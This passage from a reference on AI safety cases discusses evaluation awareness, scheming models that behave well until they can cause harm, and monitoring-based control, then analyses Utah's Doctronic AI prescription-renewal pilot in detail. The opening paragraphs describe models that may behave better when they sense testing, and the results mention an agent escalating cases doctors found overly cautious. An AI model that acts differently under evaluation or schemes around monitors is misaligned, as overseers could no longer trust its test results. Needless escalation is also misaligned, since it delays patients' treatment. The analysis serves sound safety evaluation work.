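The same ambiguity affects comparisons between models. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have had better training, or they may have been more aware of being evaluated. A good test result is about equally likely under either explanation, so it does little to settle which is right.

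Some researchers worry about scheming, in which a model deliberately behaves well until it has a chance to do serious harm. *AI companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety cases*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, roughly estimates how much proof a developer would need. Even if the evidence looked quite favourable, the writer might still put the probability of scheming at about 3%. Reducing that to 0.25% would take further evidence that is 13 times as likely to appear if the system is safe as if it isn't. Tests that a scheming model would also pass can't provide such evidence. The starting figure is a personal judgement, but the calculation shows why developers may have to argue that they can control the model whatever it intends.

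Control usually depends on monitoring, and developers often use one model to read another's actions and written reasoning. AISI reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. This trend affects the clinic less because its most important rules concern logged events.

A clinic can also observe the real task, which a developer worried about biological weapons can't do. Before launch, the agent could draft orders for the clinic's current patients while doctors continued to write the actual ones. If the trial used the same records, tools and instructions as live use, the agent would have little evidence that it was being tested. After launch, the clinic could keep observing the task by reviewing a random sample of ordinary traces.

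The clinic still needs planted cases to test for rare dangers. It can make these cases harder to recognise by copying a real patient's record and changing one line, such as adding a potassium supplement, instead of inventing a patient.

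## A worked case: AI prescription renewal in Utah

In Utah, doctors are already checking an AI agent's decisions about real patients before the agent acts alone. The agent belongs to Doctronic, a health-technology company, and renews prescriptions that a licensed clinician has written. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances such as opioids.

Normally only licensed professionals may authorise a prescription renewal. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with other state regulators to suspend a rule temporarily so that a company can test a product under supervision. In the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, signed in October 2025 despite its title, the state's licensing division promised not to enforce certain rules for 12 months if Doctronic followed an agreed procedure.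 The pilot began publicly in January 2026.

The agreement can't waive federal law. The US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

The agreement lists about 190 drugs, including blood-pressure tablets, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners such as apixaban. It also lists spironolactone, the drug in the invented clinic example.

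### The workflow

A renewal has six steps:

1. **Confirm identity and location.** The patient proves who they are through an outside identity service. According to Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*, they also confirm their location at each request.
2. **Retrieve the prescription.** The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the software matches the name to the patient. It then searches Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records, for a more recent prescription. If the dose or schedule has changed, the case goes to a doctor.
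3. **Question the patient.** The agent asks why they take the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
4. **Check interactions.** The agent reviews the patient's other medicines and supplements.
5. **Renew or escalate.** The agent applies clinical guidelines and either approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor.
6. **Send the renewal to the pharmacy.** Pharmacists can see that it came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor.

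Doctronic must log every decision point, and a model judge reviews all conversations with patients. The company should therefore have the traces it needs to evaluate each step separately.

### How review is supposed to decrease

Part 3C of the agreement's Schedule B sets out three phases.

| Phase | Cases | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
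| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Other accounts count the first 250 prescriptions differently. In January, the law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026) put the threshold at 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, as they stood in late November 2026, describe the original rule as 250 prescriptions in total. The office has since changed the rule so that each group of medications moves to phase two separately, once it reaches 250 prescriptions and the office approves.

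The new rule is safer because 250 prescriptions spread over 190 drugs would average little more than one per drug. Under the old rule, the agent could have started renewing blood thinners alone after handling hardly any blood thinner prescriptions. But counting prescriptions is weaker than counting patients, because one person may renew several drugs. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle said that many patients come back almost immediately for a second prescription, and some for a third.

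Schedule B also names the measures for each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the agent, but sets no pass marks. The state has been stricter with Nolla Health, whose newer pilot prescribes acne creams. Before Nolla's system can issue prescriptions without prior review, doctors must have agreed with it at least 95% of the time, and it must not have missed any "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that rules out treatment.

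### The medical board's objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started. In a letter dated 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members called for the pilot to be suspended immediately. They argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement about the dose, side effects, new interactions and whether the drug still works. Without that judgement, a patient could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

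State officials refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) pointed out that a licensed doctor was approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, and concluded that the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". It added that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the state could cancel the pilot at any time.

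This is a reasonable defence of phase one, but it doesn't justify phase two, when a patient may have taken the tablets before a doctor looks at the case.

The dispute then turned to what patient information the agent can access. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compared a Surescripts record with a full health record. A Surescripts record shows what pharmacies have dispensed, but it doesn't reliably show blood tests, blood pressure, new diagnoses or a hospital's decision to stop a drug.

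The office argued that ordinary renewals often rest on limited information too. Doctors covering for colleagues work through queues of refill requests, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. The office also cited an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year from not taking their medicines as prescribed, so making renewals harder has its own risks. But it conceded that the comparison was not a complete defence, since a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine them. A patient's history also matters most in long-term treatment, which is what Doctronic handles.

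The office decided not to require access to the full record, partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. It recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their record or book a free video appointment, and that it note the reason if they decline.

One of the office's reasons was that the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. That is hard to reconcile with the list, which includes metformin and statins. Elsewhere in the memo, the office notes that kidney tests are relevant to metformin and liver tests to statins. It also proposed requiring a recent blood test for patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, but no similar requirement for spironolactone, even though spironolactone affects potassium.

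Some of the memo's other proposals would make good step-level rules. Before renewing apixaban, for example, the agent would have to ask about unusual bruising, blood in the urine, new painkillers and planned surgery, and any "yes" would send the case to a doctor. The contract changes listed in the office's FAQ include the removal of two drugs, flecainide and butalbital, but not these questions. Doctronic may have adopted the questions without a contract change.

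The board has since formed a working group on AI that meets with the office regularly. Other doctors remain concerned, and in June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by physicians.

### The first results

In May the state published a data sheet on the first five months. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Here are the reported percentages as cases per 100 requests, rounded.

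| What happened | Cases per 100 |
|---|---|
| Agent recommended renewal, and the first doctor agreed | 66 |
| First doctor wanted more information, but a second accepted the renewal | 4 |
| Neither doctor accepted the renewal | 2 |
| Agent escalated, and the doctor agreed | 19 |
| Agent escalated, and the doctor thought it overly cautious | 9 |

The first doctor therefore agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and at least one of the two doctors accepted 97%. Doctors considered 31% of the escalations overly cautious.

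Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but doesn't give the number of cases, so we can't tell how precise the 91% figure is. Its 95% interval would be about 84% to 95% if it came from 100 recommended renewals, and about 89% to 93% if it came from 1,000.

Doctronic also advertises that its system matched doctors' treatment plans 99.2% of the time. That figure comes from an earlier study of 500 urgent-care consultations, and both of the company's chief executives were among the study's authors. Choosing a treatment for a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug they have taken for years, so the study provides little evidence about renewals.

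### What the figures can show

The analysis from here to the end of the section is this reference's own.

The reviewers worked for Doctronic. They used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. They could notice some gaps, and in 9% of the recommended renewals they asked for more information, such as a laboratory result. A missing fact would have been harder to notice if nothing in the record hinted at it. For example, Surescripts won't show non-prescription supplements, so if the agent never asks about them, the doctor may approve a case that only looks complete, and that approval counts as agreement. Reviewers may also defer to the agent's recommendation, as doctors did in several of the experiments described earlier.

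The 97% has a further problem. A second doctor looked only at renewals that the first had not approved, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. To see how much this matters, suppose second doctors had reviewed every recommended renewal and had also asked for more information in 9% of them. Both doctors objected in 3% of cases, so the share with at least one objection would be:

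9% + 9% − 3% = 15%

Both doctors would then have approved only 85%. The same reviews could produce an approval rate of 85%, 91% or 97%, depending on whether a renewal needs two approvals, the first doctor's approval or any one approval. Doctronic would meet Nolla's 95% threshold only under the third rule.

Second doctors backed about a third of the first doctors' requests for more information, far more than the 9% we would expect if doctors made these requests at random. We therefore can't dismiss the requests as ordinary differences of opinion.

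After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious incident. Doctronic had rated its agent's disagreements with doctors as posing anything from no risk to "minor-to-moderate" risk. This is reassuring about phase one, but a doctor had approved every renewal, so the state can't assume that the agent would be as safe alone. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system also found potential weaknesses, although the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

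Even a perfect result in phase one would leave much uncertainty. Suppose doctors followed 250 representative renewals and established that none would have harmed the patient. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful renewals would be about 1.2%. After 1,000 renewals with the same result, it would be about 0.3%. If the agent then handled 10,000 renewals a year, those bounds would allow for up to 120 and 30 harmful renewals respectively, though the true numbers could be far lower.

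These bounds assume independent cases. If 250 prescriptions came from 100 patients, a mistake about one patient's kidneys could affect several renewals. The new rule of 250 per group also allows some drugs within a group to be tested much less than others. The agreement puts aspirin in the same class as apixaban and two other drugs that reduce clotting. If the state's groups follow those classes and 200 of the 250 prescriptions are for aspirin, the other 50 can only bound the failure rate on the remaining drugs at about 6%.

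By phase three, doctors would see very few of the doubtful cases. Suppose the agent approved 1,000 renewals a month and two doctors would still have rejected 3% of them. A 5–10% sample would include two or three of those 30.

Overly cautious escalations also matter, because they delay treatment and use doctors' time. Doctronic's other chief executive, Adam Oskowitz, said the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That might help patients, but the first months' cases would be weaker evidence about the tuned version. Doctronic would also need to check that the tuned system still escalates the 19 in every 100 requests that doctors thought were right to escalate.

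### Where the pilot stands

In August the pilot was still in phase one, and the state had begun an independent review of the results. Fierce Healthcare reported that month that doctors would check a 10% sample in phase two, but under the signed agreement they would review every decision. Anyone assessing phase two would need to know which applies.

The agreement's 12 months ended in October 2026. The office can extend it, but extension isn't automatic, and the November FAQ still gives the original dates without mentioning a decision. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the state approved three more pilots under the wider programme in October, including one from August AI that will also renew prescriptions. The office now plans to have outside evaluators vet new proposals on clinical and technical grounds.

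### Hazards and checks, step by step

The table below applies the method from earlier sections to Doctronic's workflow. It lists one hazard for each step, though each step has several. The evidence comes from the state's public pages and press accounts of its data sheet.

| Step | Hazard | Step-level check | Evidence published so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm identity and location | The agent renews a drug for someone using another person's account | The log shows a completed identity check, and the name matches the label, before the agent goes on | A description of the procedure, but no error rate |
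| Retrieve the prescription | The agent renews a drug that a hospital has stopped | Test cases in which a doctor recently stopped or changed the drug | The state acknowledges that Surescripts can miss this. No test results |
| Question the patient | A patient on apixaban has signs of bleeding, and the agent doesn't ask | The transcript contains an answer to every required question for that drug | Doctors wanted more information in 9% of recommended renewals. No count of missed questions |
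| Check interactions | The agent overlooks a potassium supplement | The log shows a check on the full current list, and changing its result changes the decision | Reviewers assess this step, but no separate result |
| Renew or escalate | The agent renews when the patient needs a blood test or a visit | Test cases that must go to a doctor, with a count of those the agent renews | 91% agreement from the first doctor and 97% from either. No results from planted cases |
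| Send to the pharmacy | The pharmacy receives a different dose from the one approved | Software compares the order sent with the order approved | Successful transmission is a benchmark, but no reported figure |

The published percentages mostly concern the fifth step, which can look correct even after a mistake at one of the first four.

### A safety case for phase two

The state defends the pilot by comparing it with ordinary renewals, so a natural top claim for the next phase is that renewals that Doctronic's agent sends directly to pharmacies are no more likely to harm patients in Utah than renewals by doctors. At least six smaller claims would have to support this one.

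| Supporting claim | Public evidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent renews only permitted drugs, for the right patient and at the current dose | Partial | The state reports hard stops for controlled substances, but no error rates for identity or dose |
| 2. The agent gathers the facts a doctor would need | Weak | Reviewers saw only what it had gathered, and still wanted more in 9% of cases |
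| 3. Given those facts, it renews only when that is appropriate | Partial | Agreement was fairly high, but the sample was small and the reviewers worked for the company |
| 4. Doctors who review renewals afterwards catch bad ones before they do harm | None | The published results come from phase one |
| 5. The agent in phase two is the version that doctors tested in phase one | None | The company has discussed tuning it |
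| 6. Renewals by doctors cause at least as much harm | None | The state describes weaknesses in ordinary practice but gives no rate of harm to compare |

The evidence doesn't fully support any of these claims, so a regulator with only the public record could not yet justify the top claim. This doesn't mean that the agent is dangerous, and some of the missing evidence could be in Doctronic's monthly reports to the state.

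Claim 2 is the most urgent because the agent and the doctor who reviews its decision depend on the same interview, much as the reactor's agent and interlock shared a flow sensor. Having more doctors review the same notes would not remove this dependence.

A direct test would be fairly cheap. A nurse could phone 300 randomly chosen patients soon after their renewals, without seeing the agent's notes, and ask about their medicines, supplements, symptoms and recent hospital visits. The state could then compare their answers with those they gave the agent. If the nurse found nothing important that the agent had missed, the state could conclude with 95% confidence, by the rule of three, that the agent misses something important for fewer than about 1% of patients. That limit would apply only to gaps that a nurse's questions can reveal.
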